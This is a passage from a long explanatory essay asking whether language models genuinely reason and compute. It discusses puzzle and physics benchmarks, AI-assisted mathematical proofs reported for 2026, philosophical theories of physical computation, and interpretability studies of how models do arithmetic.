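*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test confused reasoning with writing out a very long answer. It reported a preliminary test in which the same kind of models were asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. It also pointed out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because the next move in Hanoi is trivial to work out. In Blocks World,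 a puzzle about restacking blocks, solutions are much shorter, but finding the shortest one is a hard search problem.

The reply shows that the models could produce a correct method, so their failure had some other cause. But the program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. The reply therefore doesn't show whether the models would have found the method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

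The argument from output limits is also weaker than it first looks. *The Illusion of Thinking* answers that seven or eight disks need only 100 to 200 or so moves, well within what the models could write, and that the mistakes come early. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Shojaee and colleagues dropped stacks of more than 12 disks from the experiment to address concerns about length.

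These failures may be ordinary slips in a correct method. If a model gets each move wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n moves without error with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02, the first mistake comes at about move 50 on average, near where the models failed on eight disks, and fewer than one run in a hundred gets to the end. So a sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. But the same slip rate would ruin about 72% of attempts at six disks, which take 63 moves, and the models had not yet started to collapse at that size. Slips can be only part of the explanation, because their rate seems to have gone up with the size of the puzzle.

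One likely reason is that the models did less reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that they used far fewer tokens once a puzzle was too hard for them. In its experiments, the models had to give only a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of long outputs, but they still had trouble at around eight disks. So the critics were partly right about how the models of mid-2025 handled the Tower of Hanoi.

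*The Illusion of Thinking* also tested models on River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without certain combinations being left together. It included versions that have no solution and wrongly counted the models' answers to them as failures. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested only solvable versions, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

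Later in 2025, a system that asked language models for one move at a time and took a vote on each completed a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. Newer models also do well on puzzles that nobody could have put in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on it. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in the same announcement that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A player who tries things at random may eventually finish but will waste many moves, so a model that uses fewer moves than people is working out the rules from a small amount of evidence.

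### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are language models with tools such as a code interpreter, on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. Experts in the field supplied the calculations and had not published the answers. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Most of the answers were numbers that nobody could guess, and each agent had to submit one final answer per calculation, with no hints. Every agent did the whole set twice, once with web search and once without.

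| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

This is useful for our question because most of the experts wrote their problems by changing something in a calculation from one of their recent papers, so that the published answer was no longer right. The method is much the same as the one Mirzadeh and colleagues used in the kiwi problem, but applied to research physics.

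One problem asks for the Page time of a certain black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come back out in its radiation. A published paper calculates this in five dimensions, but the problem asks for four. A physicist would need to find the paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care near the end points, where the equations break down. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this.

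With web search, Gemini and GLM both used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer. This is a clear case of matching a problem to the nearest familiar one. Astra and Opus got the problem right, which they could not have done by using the same formulas unchanged, so their answers are evidence that they made the necessary changes.

The errors of the better agents look more like human slips. With web search, Opus once used starting values from a background paper when the question specified different ones. Without web search, it had no paper to copy from and understood the question well enough to solve it. GLM made a sign error near the start of a set of linked problems, and the error carried through the rest. This error is the main reason GLM did worse with web search than without it.

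Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra's answers were right in every case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded other tests also found broken evaluations, as well as scores near the maximum. Anyone who argues from a model's failures therefore has to check that the failures are real. Astra failed only one problem when it had web search, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and the solution involved some play on the terms in the question.

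The agents might have remembered the answers. They had clearly memorised a lot of physics. Chandra and colleagues say a human couldn't do one of the problems without looking up the paper whose notation it uses, yet agents with no web access could handle problems like this. But remembering formulas doesn't mean they remembered the answers, and physicists also rely on formulas they know. A more serious worry is that some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked to the companies that make the models. It would be surprising if such leaks accounted for 49 of them.

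Search doesn't explain the result well either, because the agents got no feedback from the grader. With that feedback, a system could try a thousand answers until one was right, and its success would be little evidence of how good any single attempt was. The agents could run programs and check their own work, as a physicist with a computer does, but that still requires deciding which equations to put into the computer. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each version of the test, so small differences in the table aren't meaningful, but the gap between 49 and 21 is.

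The problems were narrow. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which the techniques are known and the result is new but not important. They add that choosing a good question comes before calculating, and that in their experience agents have poor taste in questions and don't readily switch to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. These weaknesses limit what the agents can do as physicists, but they aren't evidence that the agents fail to solve the problems they are given.

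*PHYRD* (2026) tries to separate memory from derivation more directly. It has 63 tasks in which a system must derive a published result and 43 in which it must work out what follows from changed theoretical conditions. A system that only recalls papers should do much worse on the changed versions. *PHYRD* also grades the derivation, because an invalid one can still produce a correct number.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

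Critics could accept everything about the physics and still say that the agents recombined known techniques. They would have a harder time saying this about mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve for decades.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper.

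The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that also found no errors. The proof covers the Riemann zeta function and a large family of related functions.

Its new idea builds on an older argument by the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov proved it by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each of the points he wanted to count. A function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counting repeats, so the more times each zero repeats, the fewer points there can be. He checked for repeats by differentiating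 the function. The method fails at this step for whole numbers, because nobody knows how to differentiate a number such as 17.

Alpöge and Claude avoided this problem by using a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift replaces one repeat. Alpöge had chosen the general approach after he and Claude worked out a simpler case. Claude then proposed that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have length √X, an idea that Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. So Claude came up with some of the central ideas in a proof that it and Alpöge produced together.

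Shanahan's description of a language model imitating well-formed arguments fits a short, textbook-style proof, but not a valid proof of 17 million lines that looks like nothing a person has ever written. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. People were slower to understand it. On 22 November, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide that still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove.

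On 4 December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two shapes can be the same under continuous stretching but different if the stretching must also be smooth, with no corners or creases. The conjecture said that this never happens with the four-dimensional sphere. OpenAI's model found a shape that can be stretched continuously into the sphere, but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) says the release contains a Lean proof of the central theorem and six papers, which go on to argue that there are infinitely many such shapes.

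There are two proofs, and they give different impressions of how original the model was. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that one follows a programme she helped to develop as a research mathematician. It uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined to tell four-dimensional shapes apart. The model carried out a plan that people had published but not managed to complete. The other proof, the only one the computer has checked, uses equations from physics that describe monopoles. Morrison jokes that without a Lean proof the lasagna version might be "nonsense", and has started a project to write one.

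Human groundwork was important in other cases too. In October, OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the theory of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five physicists reviewed the work in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They say that the construction rests on earlier work without properly crediting it. They also found that the theorem OpenAI offered for checking was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

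The Navier–Stokes problem is the case that best fits the critics' explanations. It asks whether the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that they can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof came from 10,000 AI agents working on their own under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents produced 300 billion tokens, an average of 30 million each. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the total would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

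The agents also had a good lead because their method was already in the literature. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had devised an approach called forcing, which uses a term in the equations that most experts leave out. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent about a year working on this approach with Anthropic's models. In August they used it to prove that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up.

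OpenAI started its own project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with this work. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied any influence but agreed that the two methods were similar. He also said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. Even if OpenAI saw none of their work, a rumour that a famous problem is within reach would help anyone decide where to use 300 billion tokens.

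The Navier–Stokes proof involved a huge search, a published method and possibly a hint, but the agents still needed the ability to solve problems. If a proof has a thousand steps and only two options at each step, there are 2^1000 possible proofs, a number with 302 digits. A search of 300 billion tokens can cover only a tiny fraction of these, so it succeeds only if most of the steps it tries are sensible. Using a checker to reject bad proofs doesn't make good ones more common.

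These proofs combine pieces of other people's work, including Stepanov's argument, in a way nobody had before. Mathematicians also build on other people's work, and pieces of mathematics that merely tend to go together do not usually add up to a valid proof. If "stitching together", the phrase Bender and Gebru's paper used about language models, also describes these proofs, it no longer distinguishes manipulating text from solving a problem.

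## What does a system have to do to count as computing?

A proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was produced, so the proofs of 2026 don't settle whether a language model computes. That depends partly on what "computes" means. The mathematical theory of computation defines abstract machines and establishes what they can and cannot do, but it doesn't determine which physical objects are such machines. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, compares this with asking whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime. We can use number theory to find out, but only after deciding by other means what counts as one cloud.

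We need a definition of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. Philosophers have been proposing definitions since the 1960s, and most of them try to fix an earlier one that counted too many systems as computing.

### Matching up the states

The simplest definition, from Hilary Putnam's early work, is that a physical system carries out a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the two change in step. A calculator easily meets this definition because, if we pair one voltage with 0 and another with 1, its circuits go through the steps of a multiplication.

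Unfortunately, a rock also passes this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a rock that warms in the sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 are paired with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, just like a circuit that keeps flipping its own output.

In 1988 Putnam turned this sort of trick into a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to its surroundings, implements every finite automaton. (A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. The proof is about automata that take no input.) Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B:

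1. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice.
2. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s1, in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7.
3. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and B as "s2 or s4 or s6".
4. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does.

The argument also works for more complex automata. Someone could list the states a calculator goes through while working out 17 × 24, pair them with the rock's states and conclude that the rock has multiplied the two numbers.

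Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the structure of the program. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass, because a voltage counts as a 0 only if somebody treats it as a 0.

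If the simple definition were right, a language model would multiply, but so would the wall, and critics and defenders of language models would have nothing to argue about.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies that Putnam's pairing covers only what the rock happened to do between 12:00 and 12:07. If someone had typed 17 × 25 instead, the calculator would have gone through different states and reached 425. The rock's states don't determine what would happen next in this way, since a rock at temperature T warms up in the morning but cools down in the evening. Chalmers therefore requires that if the system were in a state paired with A, however it got into that state, it would move to a state paired with B. The same must hold for states that never came up during the run.

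He then shows that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays where someone sets it, such as a scratch. Each dial setting provides a different series of reliable states, and together these series contain enough states to pair with every state of any automaton that takes no input.

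Automata with inputs are harder to fake because the system has to react differently to different inputs, but a system that records its inputs can still fake them. Chalmers imagines a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it meets the definition for the second, and so would count as testing for primes even though it only prints 0.

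Chalmers's solution is to look at the parts of each state. A calculation on paper has many parts, such as the digits in each column and the carry, and each part changes in a way that depends on some of the others. He requires each part of the computation to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and every combination of values to lead to the right next combination. For example, a machine that works out 4 × 17 by the schoolbook method stores the carried 2 somewhere. If an engineer changed it to 3, the machine would have to get 78 instead of 68, and nothing inside a rock behaves like that.

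Chalmers admits that a system could still count as computing when it shouldn't, if each part kept a record of what all the parts had been doing. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times as large as at the start, and before long it is bigger than the known universe. He thinks a better definition would exclude even these systems, but he doesn't have one.

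This is a good answer to the claim about the wall and to much of Searle's deeper objection. People choose which voltage to call 0, but whether the parts of a machine affect one another in the required pattern doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

### Functions and malfunctions

On Chalmers's definition, a rock still computes something, because every system implements at least a trivial automaton with one state. Chalmers accepts this because a rock and a laptop implement very different computations. Others find it odd, given how much work it takes to build a machine that computes reliably.

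Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose a stricter test in a 2024 book. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it is paired with. The warming rock fails this test because we can tell from its temperature, but not from "0" alone, whether it has reached the first 0 or the second.

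Piccinini's own mechanistic account adds the idea of a function, in the sense that pumping blood is the function of the heart. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts work together to process something, such as a string of digits, by following rules. The rules depend only on differences between portions of the thing processed, such as which digit is in which place, so the same computation can run on beads, gears or silicon. A rock doesn't qualify because it has no function. A stomach has a function but doesn't qualify either, because digestion depends on what the food is made of.

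The mechanistic account makes better sense of mistakes. Suppose a faulty calculator shows 409 for 17 × 24. If computing is only a matter of causal structure, the calculator has carried out some other computation perfectly. On the mechanistic account, it has miscomputed, because its function was to multiply. That is how most people would describe it. It is hard, though, to say where functions come from. A calculator's designers meant it to multiply, but nobody designed the steps inside a language model.

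### Does computing require meaning?

Another way to exclude rocks is to say that a computer must process representations, which are states that stand for something. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". Maley adds that the machine must act on the property that does the representing. If someone rubs out the top half of each digit in "86" on a blackboard, the result looks a bit like "00", but nobody has calculated anything. Heating a chip with a hair dryer is not computing either, because the chip represents numbers by voltage, not temperature.

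Maley holds that we call something a computer only if its symbols represent something. The usual objection is that computer science is full of machines that process strings of a's and b's that stand for nothing. Maley replies that such machines are everywhere, including light switches and deadbolts, which we don't call computers. Piccinini (2018), in *Physical Computation*, holds instead that computation does not require representation.

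The disagreement is partly about the word "computing". If a program sorts a's and b's, and its owner later decides that the a's stand for sheep, the machine still goes through the same steps, so it seems odd to say that it has only now started to compute. But we need representation to say what a machine computes. The same pattern of voltages could stand for a sum, a chess position or part of a photograph, and we can't say the machine is multiplying unless something in it stands for numbers.

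### Computing without digits

None of these accounts requires a computer to be digital. Before electronic computers, people who calculated for a living often used a slide rule, which has two scales that slide past each other. On each scale, the distance from 1 to any number is proportional to the number's logarithm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so adding two lengths multiplies the corresponding numbers.

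To multiply 17 by 24 on a slide rule, the user lines up the 1 on one scale with 1.7 on the other, finds 2.4 on the first scale, and reads the number next to it on the second. The lengths for 1.7 and 2.4 are their logarithms, about 0.23 and 0.38. These add up to 0.61, which is roughly the logarithm of 4.08. The user knows that the answer is in the hundreds, so it is 408.

The slide rule never carries a digit, and its only digits are its labels. It is an analog device because it represents a number by a magnitude, in this case a length. In Maley's electronic example, an analog computer can represent 86 as 86 volts at a single point, while a digital one represents it as 01010110, with perhaps five volts for each 1. Piccinini (2025) argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that the brain's computations aren't digital either.

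A language model might be calculating even if we find no digits or carries inside it. It reads and writes discrete tokens, but the numbers in between can vary almost continuously, and a model might multiply by combining magnitudes. Inexact results don't rule out computation either. A slide rule computes, even though two people using the same one might read the same result as 407 and 409.

### Causal abstraction

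Chalmers's requirement that each part of a computation have its own physical region is too strict for neural networks, which often spread one piece of information over many units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) keeps his idea of directly changing a part but allows more things to count as a part.

They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The network L implements the algorithm H if there is a translation τ from the network's values to the algorithm's values such that

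τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is a change made inside the network, and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as running the algorithm with the matching change.

Their example is a circuit made of XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. Gate B1 compares the first two, gate B2 compares the last two, and gate C compares B1 with B2. So C outputs 1 if both pairs match or if neither does. Psychologists use a version of this task to test abstract thinking, by asking whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

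The network has no gates. It only multiplies by weights, adds, and replaces negative results with 0. From the inputs x1 to x4, it calculates four hidden values:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)
h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

From these it calculates four more:

k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
k3 = h1 + h2
k4 = h3 + h4

The output is y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99 × k3 − 0.99 × k4).

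To translate this into the circuit, let B1 be 1 when h1 = h2, and let B2 be 1 when h3 = h4. Let C be 1 when y is 0, and 0 when y is positive.

When the network runs on (1, 1, 0, 1), the hidden values h1 to h4 are (0, 0, 0, 1), and k1 to k4 are (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which translates to C = 0. The circuit also gives C = 0, because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. But this agreement is weak evidence, because a table of all sixteen answers would give the same result.

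The next step is to replace some of the hidden values in the first run with values from another run. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the hidden values are (0, 0, 0, 0). The last two, which stand for gate B2, replace (0, 1) in the first run. The hidden values of the first run are now (0, 0, 0, 0), so y is 0 and C changes from 0 to 1. The matching change in the circuit, setting B2 to 1 while B1 stays at 1, also changes C from 0 to 1.

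The input to that run is still (1, 1, 0, 1), so the network's answer of 1 is wrong. The circuit would make the same mistake if someone tampered with B2, which a table of answers does not contain.

A false claim about the network fails the test. Suppose someone thinks that h1 and h2 stand for gate B2. Both runs have (0, 0) in those places, so swapping the values changes nothing and C stays at 0, although the circuit with B2 set to 1 outputs 1. Under the correct translation, the network has to match the circuit for every pair of inputs, and it does so for all 16 × 16 = 256 pairs for each gate.

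The example also shows how part of a network can represent a property. Geiger and colleagues require that the part carries information about the property, that the system uses this information for its task, and that the part can misrepresent the property. The pair h3 and h4 carries information about whether the last two inputs match, and the network uses this information to produce its output. The pair can also misrepresent the inputs, because after the swap it represents them as matching when they are 0 and 1.

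### How much freedom should the translation have?

Networks that learn from examples are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they couldn't find the gates in any group of units. They found them once they allowed a rotation, which means looking for a value along a direction that mixes several units. A rotation seems a modest translation, and the definition permits much stranger ones.

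Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that works out the final answer from all four inputs in one step and copies it to the output. It also has a side unit that compares the first two inputs and affects nothing. The circuit never compares the last two inputs as a separate step, but it still implements the three-gate circuit if we define B2 as "the side unit and the final answer are equal". However, to imitate a change to B1, we now have to rewrite the rule that produces the answer instead of just changing a value.

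*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit on translations, the definition becomes trivial again, because a network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for that task. The proof also assumes, mainly, that the network is big enough and that no layer loses information about the input. The result resembles another of Putnam's claims, that a system implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs.

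Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than their theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm works out which of the two names is repeated, then picks the other. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of small language models, before training, when the weights were still random. They used a second neural network as the translation and trained it to make the swaps give the right results. The match was 100%. On the task with two pairs of inputs, a small untrained network reached over 80%.

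An untrained model has no method for finding the right name, so the method must have come from elsewhere, probably the translation. Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, so a powerful enough translation can learn to recover the names, work out the answer and adjust the hidden values to produce it. In 1996 the philosopher Jack Copeland made a similar objection to claims that rocks and walls compute. He said people had chosen the computation first and then built the pairing to fit it, so they had done the computing themselves.

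An obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations and other linear maps, which have little capacity to learn the task themselves. The Pythia results support this. The largest model tested began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. Linear translations improved roughly as the model did and came close to a perfect match only when it was fully trained, whereas the most powerful translation was nearly perfect throughout training. But some networks seem to store information in ways a linear map would miss, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

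Linear maps can also give misleading results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a normal language model. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can pick out a diagonal between the neuron and this direction. Swapping values along that diagonal changes both at once, so replacing "man" with "woman" changes "is" to "are". The model then appears to implement an absurd rule that women take plural verbs. The researchers found real cases of this kind in pretrained models, including one in two-digit addition.

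Another remedy is to test the translation on new cases, which requires no assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues' powerful translation failed on names it had not seen in training. Geiger and colleagues accept a very liberal definition of implementation, but they add that a true claim of implementation isn't always a good explanation. They think an explanation is most helpful when it predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. For example, if a child solves the task with pairs of faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down.

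Testing new cases won't reveal every illusion, though. The idle neuron registers gender in every sentence, so the false rule about verbs could pass on new sentences too. To expose the false rule, one would have to show that the model doesn't normally rely on the neuron, for instance by deleting it and finding that nothing changes.

### Which computation does a language model carry out?

Under nearly all these accounts, a language model computes, if only because its network does arithmetic. The accounts differ on what would show that the model multiplies when someone asks it for 17 × 24.

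| Account | Does a rock compute? | Does a language model compute? | What would show that it multiplies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes, anything | Yes, anything | Nothing further, but a rock multiplies too |
| Causal structure | Only in a trivial sense | Yes | Its parts affect one another as the steps of a multiplication method do |
| Mechanistic | No | Yes | Its parts work together to multiply, and doing so is one of its functions |
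| Representational | No | Yes, if its states stand for something | States that stand for numbers, which the model combines into their product |
| Causal abstraction with limits on translation | Only in a trivial sense | Yes | Changes inside it have the effects that the method predicts, including on new products |

Piccinini describes computing systems at four levels: the task, the algorithm, the architecture (such as a processor and a memory) and the hardware. The disagreement about language models is about the algorithm. A model that had memorised the product of every pair of two-digit numbers would perform the task of multiplying them, and would be computing, but its algorithm would be to look up the answers.

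The accounts disagree most about wrong answers, such as the 21385 that a small Qwen model gave for 473 × 45. If causal structure is the only test, the model carried out some procedure for which 21385 is the correct output. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, a network that gets one input wrong implements an algorithm with that exception built in, but they add that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, particularly if the larger system treats the wrong output as an error and tends to correct it. Similarly, we would normally say that a schoolchild who forgets a carry has made a mistake in the usual method, rather than followed a different method correctly.

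On the mechanistic account, whether 21385 is a miscomputation depends on the model's function. If its only function is to continue text, 21385 is at worst an unlikely continuation. If post-training rewarded it for correct products, there is a good case that multiplying has become one of its functions, which would make 21385 a miscomputation. So a pretrained model and the assistant that developers make from it could write the same wrong digits, and only the assistant would have multiplied wrongly.

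Critics have their strongest case under accounts that require representation, since many of them deny that a model's words stand for anything. This objection is serious for "coconut" but much weaker for "17". A calculator's voltages represent numbers because people use them that way, and people use a model's number tokens in the same way. This argument doesn't cover the model's hidden values, because users never see them. For those, the three conditions that Geiger and colleagues use are a reasonable test. A pattern in the network represents the carry as well as anything in a calculator does if it contains information about the carry, the network uses it to write the next digit, and changing it from 2 to 3 turns 68 into 78.

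## Do trained models contain symbols and algorithms?

People argued about whether neural networks contain symbols long before large language models existed. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a famous attack on networks as models of the mind. They began by observing that thought is systematic, so that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbol system is automatically systematic because the two sentences have the same parts and the same rules combine them, but nothing in the design of a network guarantees this.

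Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that supporters of networks face a dilemma:

1. If a network has no systematic structure, it can't explain how people think.
2. If a network does have systematic structure, it is just another material for building a symbol system, like silicon, and the symbols do all the explaining.

Some network researchers replied that psychology could do without symbols. Paul Smolensky took a position in between, arguing that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them. In 1987 he showed how this could work with his tensor product representation, which stores a whole sentence as one list of numbers. It multiplies the numbers for each word by the numbers for that word's position, then adds up the results.

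Smolensky proposed a way to design a network. For language models, the question is whether training has produced anything similar without a designer. Arithmetic is a good place to look first because we know the exact answers.

### Adding on a clock

If it is 9 o'clock now, in 5 hours it will be 2 o'clock. This is modular addition, in which the count starts again after reaching a fixed number. On a clock face, this means adding angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2 o'clock.

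In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a tiny network trained only on modular addition had learned to do it with angles. A network has no hands to turn, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the total:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b
sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9 o'clock, and about −0.87 and 0.5 for 5 o'clock. The trigonometric identities give 0.5 and about 0.87 for the sum of the two angles. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2 o'clock.

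Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in three language models. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Ordinary addition doesn't start again at 12, but the models seem to store each number as a position on several clocks at once. These have 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers around the dial. The models also store the number's overall size along a straight line. (A circle stretched out along a line is a helix, which is what Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement.)

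To compute 36 + 59, for example, we can start with the dial with ten numbers, where 36 is at 6, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at 9, or 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the dial with a hundred numbers, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, which is 95.

The large dial would be enough on its own if the model could read it perfectly, but its numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the dial with ten numbers, they are 36 degrees apart, so a small error matters much less. The straight line helps with totals above 99, because 95 and 195 are in the same place on every dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use dials for accuracy. Their preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J would make many more mistakes if it only added lengths along the line.

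To test whether GPT-J uses the clocks, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, replaced its internal values for that number with the values for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The model's own values for the right number raised the score by 8.34. Values calculated from the clocks and the line raised it by 7.21, while values from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Clocks fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no real effect, so the fit isn't flexible enough to work on arbitrary data.

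However, Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the exact step that turns two positions on a dial into their total. They think the model uses identities like the ones above, but a network could do this step in other ways. The clocks also explain less about other operations, and for multiplying by 1.5 they did worse than a general statistical summary of the model's values. So we know much less about how a model gets from 17 × 24 to 408 in one pass than about how it adds.

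Llama 3.1 8B can also use its addition method on problems that aren't written as sums. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, studied how it finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in a single pass. This is less direct than counting around the twelve-month cycle, but a programmer who already had a working addition routine would do the same. It is hard to explain if the model has only learned which words tend to follow "August".

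### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than with an algorithm or memorised answers. They studied individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a network, in four language models.

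The main example is 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different features, such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron identifies the answer, 158, but many neurons each raise its score slightly, and it ends up with the highest score.

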